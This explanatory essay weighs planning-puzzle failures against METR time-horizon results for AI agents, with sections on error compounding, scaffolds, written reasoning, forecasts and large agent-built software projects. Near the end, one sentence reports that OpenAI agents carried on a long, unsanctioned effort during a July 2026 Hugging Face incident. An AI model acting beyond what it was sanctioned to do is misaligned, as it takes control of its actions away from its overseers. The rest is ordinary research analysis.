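METR also rated its tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as a changing environment. According to Second Thoughts, the average was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin reports that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the main result. Kwa and colleagues found that agents do worse on messier tasks of the same length, but that success improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. Their data can't show whether this holds for much messier tasks.

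Witkin also objects that about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have memorised. Sceptics explained success on Blocksworld the same way, and recalling a solution wouldn't be evidence of planning. The fixes to METR's own code are a partial check, because models couldn't have seen the answers. Agents did about as well on these as the contractors' times predicted, so memorised answers probably don't explain most of their success, though the set was small.

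Witkin's harshest criticism is about the people METR timed. He estimates that each task had about three successful attempts, mostly by people from METR staff's professional networks. They were also paid by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. The bonuses he describes would have offset much of that incentive. On a task that takes eight hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would earn an extra $200 by taking two hours longer, but could lose an $800 bonus for being the fastest.

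In a note replying for METR, Kwa accepts that a horizon could change by more than a quarter depending on which people are timed and how their times are averaged. Kwa still defends the growth rate, because errors in the human times barely affect it unless they are concentrated in the longest tasks. This dispute matters little to whether the tasks test planning, since timing faster people would change a task's measured length but not the decisions it requires.

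More importantly, Kwa concedes that if a program can score a task, developers can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by trial and error and learns from its scores. To avoid overestimating what agents can do in real work, METR would need more realistic tasks than the ones developers train on, which Kwa says is hard to achieve. Such training may also make success weaker evidence of planning, because an agent with enough practice may know what usually comes next in a job without having to work it out.

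A reader commenting on Witkin's Transformer article objected that METR had found similar growth in other domains. Witkin replied that those benchmarks share the same faults, including guessed times and heavy training by developers, and that the graph should not change anyone's views at all. That last claim goes too far, since he also calls the graph decent evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering, though he thinks everybody already knew that. His point about shared faults is stronger for planning, because practice on similar tasks could produce the same growth in several domains without any general improvement in thinking ahead.

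### Why agents fail long tasks

Records of failed runs give more direct evidence. Kwa and colleagues read a random sample of them and sorted each run by its main problem:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Mistakes in mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating a failed action | 12 | 2 |
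| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Planning errors caused some of the failures, but at most 13% of GPT-4's and 19% of o1's, and those figures include poor choices of tool. The difference between the two models is too small to support a conclusion, especially since o1 was failing at harder tasks. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early.

The categories may hide some planning errors. An agent might give up because an early decision left it stuck, or repeat an action because it can't find another way to reach the goal. Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to search for information they needed. The models they studied are also old, and an agent with a twelve-hour horizon may fail for quite different reasons.

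A low share of planning errors also has two possible explanations. The tasks may require little planning, or they may require a good deal and the agents may plan well enough to handle them. Counting failures can't show which is true. A better test would use pairs of tasks with the same human time and similar subject matter, where only one task in each pair has early decisions that are hard to reverse. If agents did much worse on the tasks with those decisions, planning would be a weakness that the time horizon doesn't show. If they did equally well on both, the sceptics' claim that agents succeed only at forgiving work would be hard to defend.

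Without such a test, an agent's success on a twelve-hour software task is good evidence that it can plan in the broad sense of working towards a goal through many steps and changing course when something fails. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can foresee the distant consequences of an early choice, since it may have succeeded by trying things, reading the results and undoing its mistakes.

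## Why can a model fail a puzzle yet finish a day-long software task?

A puzzle in a static benchmark and a day-long software job differ in several ways. On the puzzle, the model usually writes one long answer without tools, and a single illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. On the software job, the agent can run its code, read the error, keep notes in files and try again, and its developers have probably trained it on many similar jobs. Any of these differences could explain why the same model fails at one and finishes the other, so the most useful experiments change only one of them. These experiments suggest that, for a single model, tools and outside checks explain the gap between the two results more than the other differences do. Written reasoning explains more of the differences between models.

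### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. If it never corrects its errors, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it repairs half of them, its chance of success rises to about 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Two agents that make equally many mistakes can therefore get very different results on long tasks, depending on how many they repair.

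Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to work out how many steps a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps *H* that the model completes with probability *s* is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps without repair | Steps if the agent repairs nine errors in ten |
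|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 69 |
| 99% | 69 | 693 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. Repairing nine in ten errors has the same effect. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. The last column also assumes that the agent notices each error before the damage is permanent and makes no new mistakes while repairing it.

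Sinha and colleagues then tested whether models make such errors when they have nothing to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. This gave the model the whole plan and all the knowledge it needed.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model that was 99% accurate on every turn would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69.

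So a model can fail a long puzzle without failing at planning, which fits the Tower of Hanoi results well but not the River Crossing ones. A model that chose each move with 99% accuracy would get through eleven moves about 90% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after only a few, so its trouble there must have been with choosing the moves.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on. This could have happened because the text they had to read kept getting longer, or because it contained their own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect at that turn when the record had no errors, but past mistakes still made them less accurate.

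Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text with the most likely words will follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. It also shrank when the researchers showed a model only its most recent turns, but that works only if the task doesn't depend on anything older.

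Something similar may happen in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is rougher because readers can disagree about which step in a run was the mistake.

### Do errors accumulate this way on METR's tasks?

If every minute of a task carries the same risk of a fatal error, success rates should fall exponentially with task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed that METR's results roughly follow this pattern. In his model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

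Ord found that this fitted the original data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. That would count against the view that software agents succeed by repairing their errors.

The constant rate didn't last. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew it in February 2026, after another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. For an agent with a 50% horizon of *T*, this curve gives the success rate on a task of length *t* as:

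success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for humans was about 0.37. These values imply the following success rates:

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
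|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The new curve fits the gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons better than a constant failure rate does. With a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon should be about three times as long as the 80% horizon, and with a *k* of 0.6 it should be nearly seven times as long. For METR's recent models, it is four to ten times as long.

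The curve also makes a capable agent's failure on a short task less surprising. An agent with a twelve-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes if its failure rate were constant, but less than 40 seconds if *k* were 0.6. Ord warns that nobody knows the true value. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and its 99% horizons are about 20 times as long.

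The data record only whether an agent passed each task, not when a failed run went wrong. The falling failure rate within a task is inferred from comparing short tasks with long ones, so it doesn't establish that agents recover from their mistakes.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, even if agents never fixed their mistakes. Suppose agents have a high chance of failing in each minute of work on half of all tasks, and a very low chance on the rest. They would then fail even short tasks of the first kind but still finish some very long tasks of the second. Ord pointed out this possibility in his original paper. He also noted that a mixture of more and less able people could explain some of the difference between humans and agents.

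The value of *k* barely changed as models improved, but the overall failure rate fell at every task length. This would happen if agents made fewer errors, repaired more of them, or both, so METR's success rates can't show how much repair contributes.

### What happens when a model can plan step by step?

Letting a model solve a planning puzzle the way a coding agent works tests the value of feedback more directly. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 102 Blocksworld problems from the International Planning Competition. In one condition, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, could use a simulator to list the legal actions, carry out one action at a time, see the new arrangement and start again if it got stuck. In the other condition, it wrote complete plans. Every method had 180 seconds per problem.

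| Method | Problems solved, out of 102 | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planner (Fast Downward) | 87 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, step by step | 68 | 254,796 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, complete plans | 65 | 44,705 |

The gain was three problems, or three percentage points, and each solution cost 5.7 times as much. Göbel and colleagues ran each method only once per problem, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

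They attribute the small gain to the kind of feedback the simulator gave. It confirmed that each action was legal, showed how the blocks now stood, and reported when the goal was reached, but it didn't indicate whether the model was getting closer. A programmer can see from a failing test or an error message that something is wrong and often where, whereas here the model had to judge its own progress and sometimes did so badly. On six problems it stopped early because it judged them unsolvable, though it had solved four of them by writing complete plans.

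This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Göbel and colleagues suggest testing it with a simulator that also reports an estimated distance to the goal. The time limit is another possible explanation, since 28 of the 34 failures in the step-by-step condition were timeouts, and working step by step used about six times as many tokens per run.

The comparison is also less one-sided than it looks, because the model that wrote complete plans got feedback too. Software rejected each invalid plan and prompted the model to start again, without identifying the error, until time ran out. The model solved 65 of the 102 problems, with a median of two attempts per solved problem, so its first attempt succeeded on at most 32.

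Both methods therefore at least doubled the success rate compared with a true one-shot test. Telling the model only that its answer was invalid and letting it try again was enough for most of that gain, and showing it every intermediate arrangement added little or nothing. Some of the benefit must come from the extra attempts, but extra attempts help only if there is a reliable way to tell which one worked. Software often has such a check, because an agent can run the program.

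Agents can also fail to use available feedback. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared writing complete plans with acting step by step on 50 tasks described in ordinary English, 40 of them solvable. An agent acting step by step could ask to see the current state at any time, but it received only an acknowledgement after each action, and one illegal action ended the run. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing complete plans, while the best result for acting step by step was 40%.

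Acting step by step was no harder in principle than planning everything in advance, because an agent could have read the task, worked out a complete plan in private and then carried it out. The researchers prove that, with enough calls, such an agent would have done at least as well as the planner it copied, and the limits allowed more calls than this required. Instead, agents changed the state far more often than they looked at it, and most failed runs ended with an illegal action. Adding a critic or a memory of reflections on past attempts didn't help.

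This supports part of the sceptics' prediction that agents should do badly where mistakes are permanent. The same four models did much better when they had to think the whole task through first. The result may be weaker evidence about current frontier agents, since the models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and old. A stronger agent might check the state more often.

### Files and programs in place of memory

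In a long puzzle, a model has to track the current state in its own text. It works out each new arrangement from what it has already written, so an error in one line affects all later ones. In a software project, the computer stores the current state, so an agent that loses track can open a file to check what a function does or rerun the tests to see which ones fail.

In the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, for example, models that lost their place when writing out the moves could write a short program that printed all of them. The program kept track of the moves for the model, but it also removed nearly all the writing, so this doesn't show that memory alone was the obstacle.

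Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the scaffold can greatly affect how well even one of the strongest current models performs. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

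Managing context means deciding what a model sees of a long history, for example by shortening old parts or keeping notes on them. The higher score shows that Astra could work out the rules of many of the games once the software around it handled its history differently, though the lower score alone might suggest that it couldn't. The two scores don't show which feature made the difference, and a scaffold from the model's own developer may suit that model in other ways. ARC-AGI-3 also tests exploration more than planning from a full description.

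Better scaffolds don't always make so much difference. When METR changed its testing software, the horizons of the models it reran stayed within the uncertainty it had already reported. Both versions let agents run code and store files, so agents may gain a lot from having these tools but much less from a better scaffold around them. Chen and colleagues list separating the model's contribution from the harness's among the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

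Tools help only if the model describes the problem to them correctly. GPT-5-mini often failed to do this in the corridor puzzles of Monti and colleagues because it miscounted squares. Similarly, an agent that misunderstands what its user wants can write a program that runs without errors but does the wrong job.

### With and without written reasoning

Some puzzle scores are low because the model answered without reasoning first. In another version of their experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured how many numbers each could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't add four, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, could add more than 100. None of the models could multiply even two small tables of numbers without writing out their reasoning.

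Reasoning models also differed widely from one another:

| Reasoning model | Steps in a single turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

GPT-5 could carry out 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it solved only about a third more planning problems in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, 205 compared with 155. A long plan requires reliable execution, but something else must have limited GPT-5 on many of the problems it failed.

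Models have recently become much better at answering without written reasoning, also called chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, describes a test in which Astra was told to answer questions from 37 benchmarks immediately, without planning or checking. The paper estimates that Astra's 50% horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. By the same method, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes.

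The estimate for Astra is very uncertain because the questions were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and too few tasks were long enough to show where it would start to fail. To get a usable curve, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. This lowered the best-fit estimate from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes. With only three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate would be 43 minutes. The assumption is reasonable for tasks that take days, but the estimate depends heavily on it.

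When Astra can use tools and written reasoning, METR's new results reportedly put its time horizon at about a work week, which is 60 to 160 times as long as 15 to 40 minutes. Written reasoning can't explain the whole difference, because METR's agents can also run programs and correct their mistakes, and the tasks are different.

The results for individual benchmarks are more useful for comparing puzzles with software:

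| Test, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| KenKen (number grids) | 3% | 15% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Tower of London (moving pieces between pegs) | 37% | 70% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Competitive programming | 54% | 79% |
| Predicting software test cases | 54% | 98% |

Astra had no tools or feedback on any of these tests, yet its horizon was well under a minute for KenKen and the Tower of London and around 15 to 25 minutes for competition maths. Some of the gap between puzzles and other work must therefore come from the tasks themselves. Number grids may be hard because solving them usually means trying a possibility and going back if it fails, which is difficult to do in an immediate answer. Models have also been trained far more on competition maths than on KenKen, and these results can't separate the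 two explanations. In competitive programming, the answer is a whole program, so the model can do some of the work while writing it.

One side experiment hints at why written reasoning helps. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question, Astra's accuracy on competition maths rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contained no information about the problem, so they presumably helped by giving the model more computation before it answered. Written reasoning also provides this extra computation, and it lets the model record intermediate results.

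Written reasoning helps explain why GPT-4.1 did so badly on formal planning while GPT-5 did well. It doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at River Crossing yet finished hour-long software jobs, because the model could reason at length on both.

### Practice and familiarity

Models may do well at software because they have seen so much of it, and badly at puzzles because the puzzles are unfamiliar. The best evidence comes from competition problems disguised with random names. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems when they were disguised, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only slightly fewer. Familiar wording still helps some models, but it no longer determines by itself whether a model succeeds.

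There is also a little evidence that models draw on what they know about particular puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reproduces a Google model's summary of its reasoning on a Blocksworld problem. The prompt listed which block was on which in no particular order, but the model seemed to treat the blocks as towers from the start, probably because of prior knowledge. The researchers reformulated the problem in response. The summary omits most of the reasoning, though, so it can't show how much the model depended on this knowledge.

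Göbel and colleagues suspect that Claude Haiku 4.5 was recalling solutions. On the 49 problems that every method solved, the model's plans were mostly shorter than those of a classical planner that repeatedly tried to improve its plans. In one group of harder problems, the model's complete plans averaged about 100 actions, compared with about 145 for the planner's. The model tended to find either a short plan or none, whereas the researchers would expect someone reasoning through a problem to also find some clumsy plans.

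Recall could explain this, especially since the competition problems are public. But the model might also be using a good general method for Blocksworld, such as moving a block straight to its final place whenever possible. Such a method would give short plans even for arrangements that were not in its training data. Göbel and colleagues say confirming their account would require experiments with less familiar domains.

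The evidence that practice helps is weaker for software tasks. Reinforcement learning on them has probably improved agents, but it is hard to say by how much. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could lengthen a model's measured horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests, since many of the original test's tasks at some lengths came from these contests and public documents describe them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours. The essay suggests this may be partly because the test had only six tasks of that length, most of them from such contests, and AI companies were then cautious about teaching these skills.

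Practice could affect a time horizon in this way, but that doesn't prove it did. To test this properly, researchers could train one copy of a model on long software tasks, leave another copy without that training, and compare the two on software tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. If the training improved only the software results, practice would explain a good deal of the gap between software and puzzle performance. If it improved both, the training would have taught something more general, such as keeping track of a goal.

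Kwa and colleagues attribute longer time horizons to better reasoning, tool use and reliability. Training could have produced these improvements, so their account is compatible with either result.

### What counts as success

Planning benchmarks and METR's tests also score agents differently. A plan validator rejects a plan for a single illegal action, even if the other 99 are correct. A program that scores a software task usually checks only the finished product, so an agent can delete the wrong file and restore it, or write a function three times, and still pass.

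As Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out, a success rate alone doesn't show differences like these. An agent can reach the goal after taking an illegal step, and a failed run may have contained one small slip or never have come near a solution. Their test therefore records the first failure in each run. The right scoring rule depends on the use. A shop owner who orders a website doesn't care how many drafts the agent threw away, but a hospital would care a great deal about an illegal step in giving a drug.

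The choice of summary statistic can exaggerate the contrast further. The model with 99% accuracy per step and no ability to repair errors completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 255 steps, the number needed for eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, only 8% of the time. Researchers could accurately report that this model collapses on a benchmark of 255-step puzzles, or, if they measured its time horizon in steps instead of minutes, that it has a respectable horizon of 69 steps, the length it completes about half the time.

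A pass rate also means little without the length of the tasks. When a benchmark publishes only an overall score, METR estimates a horizon by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes a human lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6, the average from its original study. On that assumption, an agent that passes 30% of a set of one-hour tasks has a horizon of about 23 minutes, while an agent with the same score on eight-hour tasks has a horizon of about three hours.

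Scoring can't explain the whole difference, because a wrong move is an error under any scoring rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at River Crossing would fail at any threshold.

### Ranking the explanations

Tools and external memory are the best-supported explanation for why a single model can fail a puzzle yet finish a software job. In both the Tower of Hanoi and ARC-AGI-3, the same model's results changed dramatically depending on what it could use to keep track of things. Testing a current model on a wide range of planning puzzles with files and a programming language, then removing these tools one at a time, would strengthen the evidence.

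The next explanation is that outside checks let agents repair their mistakes. The arithmetic shows that repair could have a very large effect, and telling Claude Haiku 4.5 only whether its answer was right, then letting it try again, at least doubled its success rate in Blocksworld. The more specific claim, that coding agents do well because error messages tell them where they went wrong, remains unproven. In one of the two direct tests, seeing the result of each action helped little, and in the other, the agents could have checked the results but seldom did.

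Written reasoning has the cleanest experimental evidence, because researchers can switch it on and off in the same model, and the effects are very large. It ranks third here only because reasoning models could use it on both kinds of task. It would probably rank first in a comparison between an old puzzle score and a new agent's time horizon.

Familiarity is a weaker explanation than these. Renaming the terms in a puzzle isolates the effect of familiarity well, but that effect has become modest in recent models, and no one has yet run a controlled test of whether practice explains the software results.

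Scoring is hard to compare with the other explanations. Arithmetic shows that it certainly affects the numbers, but it changes how large the gap looks more than what the model can do. It matters most on long puzzles with easy steps and least on short puzzles such as River Crossing. The other explanations don't fully account for failures on these short puzzles either, so the most likely remaining cause is the one the sceptics proposed, that the model was bad at finding the right moves.

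## Which evidence better predicted what later agents could do?

Time horizons better predicted how quickly agents would improve, although METR's long-run trend was too slow. People who read the planning failures as a lasting limit of reasoning models made less accurate predictions. Sceptics were more accurate in their narrower claims that ordinary language models would not learn to plan reliably and that models would do much better with an outside check on their work.

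### What a fair test needs

A forecast is a fair test only if the forecaster didn't yet know the outcome and the prediction was precise enough to be proved wrong. Almost everyone expected newer models to beat older ones, so forecasters deserve little credit for predicting only that.

A forecast should also be tested against something other than the benchmark it was based on. If METR's early time horizons predict its later ones, the trend has continued, but agents may have improved only at the kind of task METR uses. The same flaws could inflate both the early and the later results.

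Forecasts based on horizon trends are easier to score than those based on planning results. A trend can be extended to give a number for any future date, but nobody can work out from a PlanBench score what an agent will do next year. Forecasts based on planning failures are therefore made in words, and forecasters can often defend them afterwards by interpreting a word like "reliable" more strictly.

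### How the horizon trend did

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, and METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days gives a forecast of about 3.2 hours for it. METR measured about 12 hours, nearly four times as long, and even the lower end of its wide interval, about 5 hours, is above the forecast.

Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that horizons might have been doubling faster since 2024, though they had data from few models. A later fit to models since 2024, on the original tasks, gives a doubling time of 109 days and a forecast of 9.0 hours. That is much closer, but the fit includes models from the year it is supposed to predict, so it isn't purely a forecast.

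January 2026 is a better starting point. That month METR (2026) published its revised series, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 11%, to about 5.3 hours. GPT-6 Astra came out 283 days after Opus 4.5. Anyone could have extended the published trends to that date:

| Doubling time | Models included | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | since 2019 | 14 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 24 hours |
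| 89 days | since 2024 | 48 hours |

METR's November results, from a changed set of tasks, reportedly showed that the best models had a time horizon of about 40 hours. The forecast from the fastest trend was the closest, and the forecast from the long-run trend was again too low, by a factor of about three.

The forecast depends about as much on the starting model as on the trend. With a doubling time of about 130 days, a forecast that starts from Opus 4.6 comes close to the work week, but one that starts from Opus 4.5 gives only 24 hours. Opus 4.6 may have been ahead of the trend or lucky in METR's tests, and either would raise a forecast that starts from that model alone.

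Some forecasters expected too much progress. The fast scenario in *AI 2027* assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the scenario had models completing software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and more than a year by the end of 2027. The reported time horizon of one work week is far shorter, even at a success rate of only 50%. The scenario's forecasts have since been updated. The horizon data therefore supported a forecast of fast, steady growth better than one of accelerating growth.

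### How the planning sceptics did

In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their view, shared by many other researchers, that standard language models were "unlikely to achieve more System 2-like approximate reasoning capabilities critical for planning tasks". Psychologists call slow, deliberate thinking System 2.

This was right about the models they meant. GPT-4.1, an ordinary model, came out seven months later. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2026), a later version of Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's planning study, reports that GPT-4.1 solved only 20 of the 360 competition problems, and none once random strings replaced the names.

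Valmeekam and colleagues were more cautious about reasoning models, which had been available for only a week. They called o1-preview's performance "still far from robust", but suspected that a limit on its reasoning was holding it back. They wrote that removing the limit might improve accuracy but make costs even less predictable. Later reasoning models did write far longer plans, including a valid 1,729-step plan by GPT-5.

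Shojaee and colleagues made the bolder suggestion in June 2025 that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The word "may" makes this hard to refute, but most of the later evidence on planning is against it. GPT-5 came out two months later and matched the classical planner LAMA on the competition problems, and in February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the best classical planner in the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems when random strings replaced the names, only 14 fewer than with the original names.

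Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport behind the random strings, so it may have drawn on what it knew about those puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues found no sign that it recognised the other four domains, yet its total there fell only from 141 to 134. A model that depended on recalling familiar puzzles should have lost much more. These results show that the gains of reasoning models extended to large new problems with unfamiliar names. But nobody asked Gemini to write out thousands of Tower of Hanoi moves, so they don't show that it would pass Apple's own test.

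At the start of 2025, Gary Marcus predicted that agents that year would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". He based this on a broader distrust of neural networks, not just on planning tests.

Marcus's forecast held up fairly well on reliability. Opus 4.5, which set the record in November 2025, had an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes, meaning it would fail about one in five tasks that take a person that long. But the forecast's exception for very narrow uses makes it hard to prove wrong. If software development counts as a very narrow use, Marcus had allowed for most of what agents achieved that year. Otherwise, he underestimated how useful an unreliable agent could be to a programmer who can test its work.

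### Models alone and models with help

Some of these disagreements disappear once it is clear whether a claim is about a language model alone or a model with tools. Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that much of the recent progress probably came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers, and less from larger models. He called this a vindication of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with conventional programs that follow explicit rules.

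Tools used during the test could explain part of the growth in time horizons, since METR's agents run code throughout a task. But models also became far better at planning without tools. Corrêa and colleagues gave them none, and the best score still rose from 20 to 245 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The sceptics advised pairing a language model with a program that checks its plans, and this approach has done well. Valmeekam and colleagues cited earlier tests in which such a system solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems and 70% of Logistics problems. The best ordinary model alone solved 62.6% of the full Blocksworld set. A coding agent that checks its work with software tests is less safe, because tests can miss mistakes that a plan validator would catch.

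In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025), Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam later explained reasoning models in similar terms. They accept that these models are much better at planning, and attribute the improvement largely to training that rewards answers an outside program has checked, which in effect builds some of the checker's knowledge into the model.

This is consistent with the group's original claim but makes it much less useful as a forecast. If training against a checker can teach a model to plan, developers can repeat it wherever they can check answers automatically, which includes a good deal of software work. The group's objection about guarantees still applies, since a model trained this way can still be confidently wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded in 2024 that nobody could deploy such a system in safety-critical settings where some mistakes are irreversible.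 This is advice about acceptable risk more than a prediction, so later capabilities can't prove it right or wrong.

### Two large software projects

Long software projects are a better test of both kinds of evidence because neither benchmark includes them. They also address one of Marcus's objections, that METR looks at jobs lasting a day or two, while a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years.

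In February 2026 Anthropic described one such project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same code for about two weeks. In nearly 2,000 sessions costing about $20,000, they wrote a compiler of roughly 100,000 lines that could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

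The agents did the programming, but Carlini built the system that kept them running, supplied existing compiler tests, and changed how the tests reported errors so that the agents could use the results. GCC, a mature compiler, served as a reference for correct results.

When the agents began compiling Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini intervened by having GCC compile most of the files, so that different agents worked on different files and fixed different bugs. The agents could do the separate jobs well, but a person had to plan how to divide the work.

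The compiler also had serious limits. It relied on GCC for a small part of booting Linux on one type of processor, and its programs ran slower than those GCC produced with optimizations turned off. Towards the end, new features and bug fixes often broke existing features. Early design choices may have made later changes harder, although large human projects have the same trouble.

The second project was Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. A port rewrites an existing program for a different language or system. The Bun port covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising the agents. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read carefully, so the engineer had to rely heavily on Bun's existing tests. The agents could also use the original program to answer most questions about what the new one should do, so porting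 Bun required much less design than writing it had.

Anthropic owns Bun and sells the models used for the compiler, so it benefits when these projects look impressive. People are also more likely to publish successes than failures.

A time horizon of twelve hours doesn't rule out such successes. Suppose a skilled person would need three months, or about 480 hours, to write a similar compiler. Extending the success curve for Opus 4.6 to that length, far beyond METR's longest tasks, gives about a 10% chance of success. The real chance was probably higher for this project, because the agents had unusually good tests and a person who could rescue them, which is more help than METR's average task gives.

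Both projects are strong evidence against the claim that agents built on language models can't sustain long work. They also fit the narrower sceptical view well, because the agents in both projects could check their work against something reliable and undo their mistakes. Neither project required the agents to decide what was worth building or to get an irreversible step right the first time.

Other outcomes are harder to interpret. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes a suite of 12 applications that appeared in public code repositories within 12 days of development, but nobody has verified that these early versions are complete or reliable. The paper also cites a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Over the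 same period, purchased software gained a larger share of US investment, and installations of the commercial programs the paper tracks increased.

The survey suggests that some organisations trust agents enough to change what they buy. This evidence is further removed from METR's tests than any programming score. But an organisation that decides to build a replacement may not have one that works a year later, when someone has to maintain it.

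In July 2026, OpenAI agents also sustained a long, unsanctioned effort during the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that estimated success on two-to-four-hour research tasks inside the company doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

### Models measured both ways

If planning scores and time horizons measured unrelated abilities, a model's result on one would say little about its result on the other. Five models have results on both the competition problems and METR's tasks:

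| Model | Problems solved, out of 360 | Solved with random names | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | about 30 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 3.6 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | about 4 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6.4 hours |

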